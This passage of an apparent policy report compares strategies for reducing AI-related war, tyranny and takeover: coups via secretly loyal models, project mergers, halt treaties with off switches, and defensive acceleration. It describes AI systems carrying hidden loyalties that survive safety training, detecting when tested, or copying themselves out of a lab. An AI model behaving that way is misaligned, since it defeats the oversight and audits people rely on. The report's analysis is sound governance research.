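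A second route is secret loyalty. An executive or a few engineers at an AI company could train a system that appeared to serve its users but would help the plotters seize power. If AI systems were designing their own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. Governments and armies that bought the systems might never find out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite experiments in which behaviour that researchers had hidden in language models survived safety training, so the idea is not purely speculative. However, nobody has hidden anything as complicated as loyalty to a plot in a system as capable as the plot would require.

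The third route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. During an intelligence explosion, the leading project's internal systems might be far better than anything available outside. A few insiders could set huge numbers of copies of these systems to work on political strategy, cyberattacks or new weapons, while potential opponents had only the older public version.

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could reduce that number. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 13 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. A plot also may not need to control the whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the other units accepted the result or could not respond in time.

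Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each route:

- AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order.
- Independent experts should check systems for secret loyalties before governments or armies use them.
- Several groups should have access to the most capable systems, and the military should buy from more than one developer.
- Developers should tell outsiders what their systems can do and what rules they follow, and should record how staff use the most powerful ones.

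Checks for secret loyalties should also help against AI takeover. A system that secretly serves an executive and one that secretly serves its own goals both look obedient until they act, so a method that reveals hidden goals could expose either. Wider access is riskier, because each additional group with a very capable system might lose control of it or let someone steal it. Giving access to a parliament's auditors and a court's experts would add much less danger than giving it to the public.

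The main weakness is that the people best placed to carry out a coup would often be in charge of the safeguards. A company's chief executive might appoint the auditors, or a president might choose who supplies the army. Checks that neither could remove would be much easier to set up before anyone has AI powerful enough to make a coup tempting.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Some people would rather trust a well-meaning AI system than any human ruler. Others dislike the idea but expect it to happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee at a large AI company who thought a benevolent AI would end up ruling everyone. The employee would have preferred a different outcome, but this one seemed much better than their worst fear, that everyone might die.

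Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) brought the subject wider attention on 18 November. Dean Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, but he wrote in a personal capacity. In October, he had urged a Harvard audience to reject the idea that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He explained that people in the industry do not agree that this would be good, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026): "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."

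The argument became a public dispute between companies on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in reporting that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. As evidence of Dario Amodei's view, Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei said that when lives or safety are at stake in a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Mills also noted that Amodei had described many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

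Rival executives took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

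Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thought was often desirable. He also said there might need to be limits on how independently AI develops its own successors. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for talking about human control without changing their products. Axios,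 which published both of Mills's articles, stood by its reporting.

Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction, since they concern tasks. The hardest to fit is from a 2024 essay, where Amodei imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. Distributing resources this way would be a large part of governing, but Amodei raised it as one possibility and did not recommend it.

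Outside commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and pointed to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic.

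Mowshowitz was more worried that no AI company has a workable alternative. A company might never decide to hand anything over, but if AI systems do most of the work and people cannot follow it, human approval may become a formality. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has proposed using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones weaker. Mowshowitz replied that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak did not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thought every other plan he knew of was at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

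On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and proof of adequate safeguards before AI passes each new threshold of capability. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether the proposal would restrain AI depends largely on who would set the thresholds and whether they could refuse to let AI pass one.

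"Human control" also does not specify which humans, so a dictator with perfectly obedient AI systems would qualify. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes excludes that case in principle, and the safeguards against coups are meant to prevent it. Altman and Brockman describe another protection in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Merging the competitors into a single project would remove that protection.

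### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compared a single Western AGI project with several by looking at racing, power and information security.

Merging would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps by less than it seems. Teams within the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies may look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

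A merger could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling the West's computing power might speed up the American project, and a longer lead would let it pause when AI became dangerous. If the United States were 12 months ahead and a merger saved it 6 months, its lead would grow to 18 months. But if China responded with a merger that saved it 8 months, the lead would shrink to 10. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, have fewer new ideas, or provoke China into blockading Taiwan. Even with a longer lead, a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

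Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. A merged project would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would not have to sell its best systems to stay in business, so everyone else might have much weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the government, since a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. These changes would make all three routes to a coup easier.

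A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. It would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start earlier. If three projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their best model stolen, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 27 per cent. A single project would be safer if its chance of theft were 15 per cent, but not if extra attacks raised that chance to 35 per cent. Hadshar and Davidson think merging is more likely to keep models away from weak thieves than from China, which would have the skill to steal them and an even stronger reason to do so.

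| Factor | Likely effect of merging | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Less | Regulation might achieve much the same without a merger |
| Racing with China | Unclear | How strongly China responds |
| Concentration of power | More | Whether anyone can design checks that last |
| Theft of models | Unclear | Whether better defences outweigh stronger attacks |

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that merging is probably harmful on balance, because its clearest effect is to concentrate power further and its benefits are doubtful. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

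### What could reverse the verdict?

Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and admit that a much higher estimate could change their conclusion. Suppose merging cuts the risk of AI takeover by a fifth but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Merging then does more good than harm only if the risk of takeover starts above 15 per cent. It would remove 1.6 points from a starting risk of 8 per cent, which is less than the 3 it adds, and 10 points from a starting risk of 50 per cent.

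This reply works only if merging reduces the risk of takeover. If a merger intensified the race with China so much that the risk rose by a fifth, the case against merging would be stronger the higher the starting risk. Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely therefore needs to know how China would respond before supporting a merger. They may also prefer a halt, which would leave no project racing.

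Another reply is that regulation of several competing companies, the alternative to merging them, may turn out weak or clumsy, especially since regulators have so little experience of catastrophic risks from AI. Separate companies may also be unable to keep out state-backed hackers. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could require strong security at several companies and help provide it, but say they are not experts on this. A competent government would be better at both regulating several projects and running one, so anyone who argues for one approach by assuming good government should assume it for the other too.

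Some supporters of merging think it will happen anyway, so it is better to start early and do it well. They argue that training runs may become too expensive for more than one project, that the leader may pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer matter, or that the government may take over for national security reasons. Hadshar and Davidson find none of these reasons convincing. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two projects could share the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also work with several contractors, as it does for weapons. To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, it could require the leader to sell cheap access to nearly its best systems, or to sell rivals copies of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one.

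A single project could be much less dangerous if it had a narrow job. It might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. This second design keeps more groups independent, but the central body would need enough power to enforce a refusal.

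Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan for a single project that would keep checks on the project in place once it was extremely powerful. Companies share their products because they need customers, whereas a merged project would share its products only because of a policy, which is easier to abandon.

### Policing the whole world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn that nobody knows how to put back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

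Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could make nuclear weapons at home from ordinary materials. If one in a million of the world's 8 billion people would use such a bomb, there would be 8,000 attackers. Even if the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would still succeed, so policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom describes one way to do this, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour and officers respond at once.

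Other black balls would tempt governments instead of individuals. If a new weapon let whichever state struck first destroy its rival safely, surveillance of citizens would not help, and some authority would have to restrain the states. Bostrom concludes that protecting a vulnerable world in general would require both very effective policing and strong global governance. He leaves open whether the world is vulnerable, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is not. He does not recommend building the surveillance system he describes now, and he recognises that it could make a global tyranny more likely or harder to remove.

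Advanced AI could be a black ball if anyone could build it cheaply and a single misaligned system could take over. AI would also make mass surveillance practical, since no government could hire enough people to watch everyone. The argument for such surveillance is weaker if powerful AI continues to need huge data centres, because inspectors could then watch a few hundred sites and leave everyone else alone. It is also weaker if defences improve as fast as the dangers. Bryan Caplan's estimates are a reason for caution because he thought totalitarian world government was far more likely if only one country remained. Enforcing a halt to AI development would require some of the same powers.

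Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has made the case for an international AGI project, which would try to get the benefits of central control without giving them to one country. If the first AGI project could become a de facto world government, it matters a great deal who governs it, and a project governed by several countries would be harder for any one leader to capture.

Suppose each of three governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be dictator while the project is running. A project run by one of them has a 10 per cent chance of serving a dictator. If every major decision needs the approval of two of the three governments, the chance that would-be dictators can control the project falls to 2.8 per cent. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because the same economic shock or propaganda could affect all three countries. The governments might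 also agree to dominate everyone else.

If all the project's data centres were in one country, that country's army could seize them regardless of how the members voted. The members could put the computers in several countries and split the digital keys, so that no member could run the most capable systems without the others. However, this would slow their response if a system started to escape control. They could reduce this problem by letting any member switch the systems off but requiring several to switch them on.

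In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar cite the success of Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications network. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed some support from other members. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could hold more than 40 per cent. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat shows that a leading country can gain more from sharing a valuable technology than from keeping it to itself.

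The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. An AGI project without China could similarly leave the most dangerous race in place, while one that included China would have to share its most sensitive technology with a government that many members distrust. The United States also could not use satellites to dominate its partners. A country that could use AGI to do so would have much less reason to accept a smaller share of the votes.

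## Can any strategy lower all three risks at once?

Two kinds of strategy might reduce the risks of war, tyranny and AI takeover together. One is an internationally enforced halt to AI development. The other is defensive acceleration, which would let development continue but speed up protective technologies so that no attacker, dictator or misaligned AI system could do too much harm. A halt needs a strong shared authority, which supporters of defensive acceleration hope to do without.

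### What an off switch would need

Barnett and Scher see too little political will for a halt today, so they mainly ask governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They could also use it partially, for example by stopping the largest training runs but leaving existing services alone.

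*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Barnett, Scher and two MIRI colleagues, would have the United States and China run the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other powers.

Governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would use sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility; that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. The search would have to be thorough, because the danger depends on the number of chips that stay hidden, not their share of the total. If the world had 20 million H100s and inspectors found 98 per cent, the missing 400,000 could still fill a huge data centre.

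The treaty would then ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train, so nobody could legally train another system on that scale. People could keep using existing AI, but inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips to check that their owners were running old models and not training new ones.

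Limits on chips and training would not be enough, because more efficient methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed would take about two years to train a system using 10^24 calculations. After five years of progress at that rate, they could train an equally capable system in about three days. To enforce the limits, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the MIRI team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, but allow work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

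Someone also has to decide when to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states could decide, but they don't choose among them. Whoever decides would have to weigh the expense of a false alarm against the possibly fatal consequences of acting too late. Barnett and Scher describe a halt in three stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of a laboratory. They would then pause development for months or years, and use that time to prepare a moratorium that might last decades. Governments might also have to act before any emergency, since there may be no clear warning before a catastrophe.

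If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI project. They could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of proven success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The MIRI team would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. A government losing patience could claim that these conditions had been met, and one behind in AI could keep asking for more proof.

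Other proposals differ in how long and how strictly they would restrain AI development. *A Narrow Path* proposes measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then international institutions that can survive political rivalry, and only then the scientific groundwork for very powerful AI under human control. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let developers continue above a computing threshold if they passed audits of their models, security and management, and public AI safety institutes could pause work they judged too risky. Governments would probably accept this more readily than a ban, but it relies on audits to detect danger, and leading AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them.

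### Why a halt could reduce both takeover and war

A halt would reduce the risk of AI takeover because nobody would build a system capable of it, and researchers would have more time to solve alignment. It would also reduce the risk of war because neither superpower would expect the other to gain a decisive advantage soon. In the earlier bargaining example, the falling state attacks because its chance of winning is about to drop from 50 to 10 per cent. If the halt keeps that chance at 50 per cent, an even split of the prize can last.

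MIRI's *Summary* adds the condition that countries build the off switch together. If one country won a race to superintelligence and then imposed a halt on everyone else, it would already have the power to rule them, so the risk of permanent tyranny would be much higher than under an agreement between rivals who could still resist each other. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium even for a jointly built switch.

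### Could the enforcers become tyrants?

The powers needed for a halt would be useful to a dictator, because officials would know where all the large computers were, who could build advanced AI and what those people were working on. MIRI argues in its draft that the present course is worse. It expects a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

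A halt would also deny a would-be world ruler the tools that could make tyranny permanent. Without more advanced AI, the ruler would still need human soldiers, officials and successors. The treaty would not reduce the number of independent countries, and Bryan Caplan put the risk of lasting world totalitarianism at 0.1 per cent if that number did not fall. However, existing AI can already help with mass surveillance, and a halt would leave it in place. The United States and China might also use their seats on the executive council to keep other countries weak.

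The longer the halt lasts, the greater the danger that someone turns the enforcement system into an instrument of world rule. If that chance were 0.2 per cent each year, it would add up to about 2 per cent over ten years and nearly 10 per cent over fifty. The MIRI team proposes control by several governments, narrow legal powers and transparency. The research ban would help keep those powers narrow, because inspectors could leave most people alone as long as dangerous AI needed large data centres. But it would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, which the team admits is normally a bad idea.

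### Could enforcing a ban start a war?

In 2023 MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a moratorium. Its members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike," as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes him. If the United States and China both supported the moratorium, few other countries could defy them for long. But if one of the two broke it, the other could not enforce it militarily without attacking a nuclear-armed great power.

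Much depends on how long a country would need to build dangerous AI after openly breaking the agreement. The MIRI team thinks this could take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, leaving plenty of time for sanctions. Their draft allows the chips to be kept, because people want to keep using today's AI and a stricter treaty would be harder to agree on. If a country could then build dangerous AI in two months, sanctions would probably work too slowly, and its rivals might think they had to attack at once.

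A halt would still have an advantage over deterrence by sabotage, because inspectors could clear up false suspicions and everyone would know the limits in advance. Whether it made war less likely overall would depend on how often countries broke it. Suppose an AI race carries a 1 per cent annual risk of great-power war and a halt cuts this to 0.5 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent annual chance of a serious violation, and one violation in ten leads to war, enforcement adds 0.5 percentage points and brings the total risk back to 1 per cent.

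### What if the halt is partial, or fails?

MIRI estimates in its draft that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A partial halt could therefore give the lead to whoever cared least about safety, though the extra time might be enough to negotiate a wider agreement. Hidden projects pose a similar problem, because leaders who suspected that one was close to superintelligence would have to choose between trusting the halt and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

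The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that the two countries would first pause all new training, then resume slowly, with companies publishing their algorithms and letting outsiders use their models. The group calls this Plan A and prefers it to a full stop, which it calls Plan S. It expects any treaty to break down eventually, as the START treaties on nuclear weapons did after thirty years, and would rather meet superintelligence under a working treaty than in a chaotic race after one collapses.

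Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, because more computing power could help researchers make AI safer. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares these data centres to tinder because they would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make the explosion about five times faster. In Davidson's example, the explosion would otherwise have taken a year, and that estimate implies it would instead take about two and a half months.

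| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | A year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | Less than a day |

Better algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies would publish new methods and a joint body would forbid the dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. Keeping discoveries secret would not solve this. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to restrict publication and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know about any highly efficient method, and either could secretly use it.

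Plan A's main safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could quickly destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Davidson doubts that either would do it, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would also discourage China from destroying American data centres after a violation, since America would destroy China's in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy.

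Davidson tentatively prefers to stop chip production first and let AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. MIRI's draft would also restrict research, but it would let factories keep making chips for monitored sites, so a milder version of the problem remains.

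Whether a treaty to halt AI development lowers the risk of AI takeover, given that it might collapse, depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. In a hypothetical example, a treaty has an even chance of lasting. If the risk of takeover is 10 per cent without the treaty, 2 per cent if it lasts and 40 per cent if it collapses, signing raises the overall risk from 10 to 21 per cent. If the three figures are instead 80, 10 and 90 per cent, signing lowers the risk from 80 to 50 per cent. People who think takeover is likely without a treaty therefore have more reason to accept a fragile one.

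Davidson also fears that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms. If the race resumed and China won, he thinks the result would likely be a single global dictator. He still expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of a global dictator. The AI Futures Project itself says a full stop might be better than Plan A, especially if the treaty would last and training more capable systems early on would do little for safety.

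### Protection without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted people to develop technologies that make defense easier than attack and that work without a central authority. His examples include secure software, clean indoor air, faster vaccines, local energy supplies and tools that help people judge what is true.

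Defensive technologies could reduce all three risks. A country with secure networks and resilient supplies would be harder to conquer, so it would have less to fear from a rival's lead in AI and less reason to strike first. Encryption and local production would make it harder for a government to spy on people or starve them into obedience, and protection against terrorists would weaken the case for mass surveillance. A misaligned AI system would probably need to break into computers, manipulate people or threaten them with weapons, and the same defences could block some of these methods.

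Holden Karnofsky made a related suggestion in a 2022 essay comparing AI development to a race through a minefield. Careful developers could quickly deploy safe AI systems to find security holes and guard against dangerous systems from less careful developers. The careful developers would need to be at or near the front, so this could become another argument for racing. Carl Shulman has discussed an approach that depends less on who is ahead, in which rival governments jointly build AI systems that both trust to enforce an agreement between them. This would address the commitment problem behind many wars, but only if each side could check that the systems had no hidden loyalty to the other.

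MIRI objects that some attacks may always be easier than defence, and gives biological weapons as its main example. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to prepare for many. General defences, such as air filters and germ-killing lamps, help because defenders can use them without knowing the pathogen in advance. Suppose these prevent 70 per cent of infections. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, that number falls to 0.9 on average and the outbreak dies out. If each would otherwise infect eight, it falls to 2.4 and the outbreak keeps growing. An attacker could design the pathogen with these defences in mind.

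The AI Futures Project agrees that biological weapons strongly favour the attacker. It recommends heavy spending on defence, but would rather keep the most capable models away from dangerous people altogether, so it advises against publishing them. Withholding these models is a problem for defensive acceleration, because open models help keep power dispersed.

Software companies might eventually fix nearly every weakness in important systems, but MIRI's draft warns that attackers could have capable AI before the repairs are finished. Superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for. If the AI systems that run the defences were trained with the same methods as the dangerous ones, they may share the same hidden faults.

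A technology can also protect one country by threatening another. A perfect missile shield, for example, could provoke the kind of preventive war described earlier. Defensive acceleration is therefore safest when it favours protections that every country can have at once, such as clean air and secure hospitals, which threaten nobody.

Defence is still worth pursuing despite these objections. Better air filters, for example, would be useful with or without a halt and would do little to help a dictator. But the objections suggest that defence alone may not stop superintelligence, and Buterin has moved towards this view. In January 2025 he proposed, as a last resort, the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would need approval from all three of a set of international bodies every week to keep running. The bodies would have to approve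 all the machines or none, so that nobody could shut down only a rival's.

### Giving several states an off switch

A 2026 proposal for shared monitoring takes divided control further. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few secure sites and supervise AI development there, much like the international AGI project described earlier. Member states would have remote off-switches, and perhaps 30 per cent of the states acting together could shut the chips down against the organisation's wishes. The sites would be far from cities, so that if the organisation fell into the wrong hands, a powerful state could destroy them with missiles without killing many people.

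The low voting threshold makes it easier to stop something dangerous than to protect it. Suppose there are 20 members, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of recognising a real danger and voting to stop. The chance that at least six will do so is about 98 per cent, but the chance that at least eleven, a majority, will do so is only 41 per cent. If each member also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting a shutdown for bad reasons, the chance that at least six will want one is only about 1 per cent.

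Allies would often vote together, so a bloc of six could threaten to switch off AI that hospitals and power companies relied on. The switches also wouldn't affect chips that a government had hidden or altered. The missiles could protect the world from a captured organisation, but they would also let a mistaken government start a war.

Persuading the leading countries to join could be dangerous too. The proposal relies partly on warnings that other states may attack AI projects outside the system. If the United States refused to join and one of those states attacked its projects, an attempt to divide power peacefully could cause a great-power war. This danger would be much smaller if the United States and China joined willingly, but then an ordinary treaty would also be much easier to negotiate.

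### Where politics stood in late 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories.

Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make it binding. For now, the accord might help companies notice a misaligned system, but it does not require them to stop at any level of capability. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police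 yourselves." The accord also makes no demands of China, so it does little about the race between China and the United States.

A worldwide off switch would require governments to bind themselves and one another. Axios reported in July that the AI Futures Project recognised obstacles to its own plan, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. The UN Security Council, which Barnett and Scher name as one possible authority, can impose binding sanctions and authorise force. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could restrain either country only with that country's consent.

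## How do published comparisons choose, and do their choices hold up?

Two published comparisons cover most of the strategies described so far. Convergence Analysis found that the best strategy depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AGI arrives, whereas MIRI's technical governance team preferred a halt to every alternative. Neither assigned numerical probabilities to the three dangers. A hypothetical numerical example can show which of their assumptions matter most.

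### How Convergence Analysis ranks outcomes and strategies

Martin, Bullock and Katzke start with an ordering of outcomes in four steps:

1. Prevent human extinction, and any permanent future in which suffering outweighs flourishing.
2. Prevent lock-in of a future far worse than it could have been. Their example is a surveillance state with an unaccountable elite, where most lives are still worth living and extinction is unlikely.
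3. Prevent any unnecessary lock-in, even of values slightly better than those of today's Western democracies.
4. Keep the world safe from existential risks while people with different values go on making moral and political progress.

The early steps are "essential priorities", and the later ones matter once those are secure. Martin, Bullock and Katzke call the list a set of heuristics that people with different moral views could share. None of the four steps mentions war. A war that caused extinction would belong in step 1, and one that left a lasting tyranny would belong in step 2. A war that killed five billion people but allowed the survivors to recover has no obvious place. Leaving out such a war makes sense if only permanent losses count, but then the list gives no guidance on how much risk of one to accept.

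They compare three strategies. In cooperative development, several developers continue under national and international rules, and the most trustworthy ones use their lead to build defences. In strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies centralises AI development and tries to get aligned AI first. In a global moratorium, governments limit computing power to slow or stop advanced AI until safeguards exist.

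The choice among these depends mainly on two variables. One is alignment difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods such as learning from human feedback are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as tools for inspecting what happens inside a system. At levels 8 to 10, researchers need fundamentally new approaches, or alignment is impossible. The other variable is the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker, which is roughly AGI. Martin, Bullock and Katzke combine the two in a chart, and their explanation of it gives roughly these preferences:

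| Time until AGI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three years or less | Possibly a moratorium | Possibly a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Up to 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

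If AGI is decades away, regulators can learn from experience and researchers may find a safer kind of AI, so there is little reason to centralise power or stop development. If it is only a few years away, dangerous abilities may spread faster than defences, and a single strong project could restrain misuse. If alignment is nearly impossible, it doesn't matter who wins the race to AGI, because the winner loses control too. Martin, Bullock and Katzke call this a "suicide race". They also think a moratorium may be necessary when AGI is very close, even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to adapt to the other dangers.

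### What the chart can and cannot settle

The summary and the explanation of the chart don't quite agree about strategic advantage. According to the summary, it does best when alignment is easy and AGI is less than five years away. According to the explanation, on somewhat short timelines it gains as alignment gets harder. Both could be true. If alignment is moderately hard rather than easy, regulators have more trouble making every company align its systems, so one careful project looks better than several. If alignment is very hard, even the careful project is likely to fail, and a moratorium looks better still. But someone who expects easy alignment and AGI in four years would get a clear recommendation from the summary and a much weaker one from the explanation.

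A more important limitation is that the chart is for someone who starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies. Martin, Bullock and Katzke admit that this is unrealistic, and say they assumed it to isolate the effects of the two variables. Elsewhere they write that strategic advantage has the most intrinsic risk, because it would lead to an arms race, might provoke a pre-emptive war, and would leave a single project that the wrong people could capture. A reader has to add these risks separately. The chart therefore shows when racing becomes more attractive than it would otherwise be, but it can't show that racing is worth the risk of war. Someone who strongly opposes racing for fear of war could accept the whole chart and still oppose racing in every case.

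Martin, Bullock and Katzke assume that all three strategies are feasible, although they think cooperative development would be the easiest to achieve and a moratorium the hardest. This assumption matters most when AGI is very close, because a government with three years left may have the strongest reason to want a moratorium but has the least time to negotiate one. They suggest agreeing on triggers in advance, such as AI that can fully replace human researchers, or the first death deliberately caused by a misaligned system. This would help only if the trigger came early enough.

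The passage of time can also change the recommendation, even for someone who learns nothing new. Someone who in 2024 expected AGI in 2034 had a medium timeline and, if they also expected alignment to be moderately difficult, would probably have favoured cooperative development. If in 2030 they still expect AGI in 2034, they will have only four years left and should favour strategic advantage or a moratorium. A strategy for the next few years therefore has to include a way to switch approaches.

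Martin, Bullock and Katzke do consider switching between strategies. Cooperative development can turn into strategic advantage or a moratorium, for example through stricter and stricter rules. Strategic advantage is hard to leave, because a race destroys the trust that an agreement needs. A moratorium could give way to cooperative development, but AI might then advance very fast if chips had improved in the meantime. They conclude that someone who is unsure should usually start with cooperative development.

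That advice doesn't account for how much could be lost by choosing wrongly. In a made-up case, cooperative development loses 5 per cent of the future's value if alignment is easy and 80 per cent if it is very hard, while a moratorium loses 10 and 30 per cent. Cooperative development is better if alignment is easy, but the moratorium has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of very hard alignment is above about 9 per cent. Someone 85 per cent sure that alignment is easy should then choose the moratorium, though they would choose cooperative development if they followed the chart. To avoid this mistake, they would need to know how much better the best strategy is in each case, as well as which one it is.

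### MIRI's ratings of four scenarios

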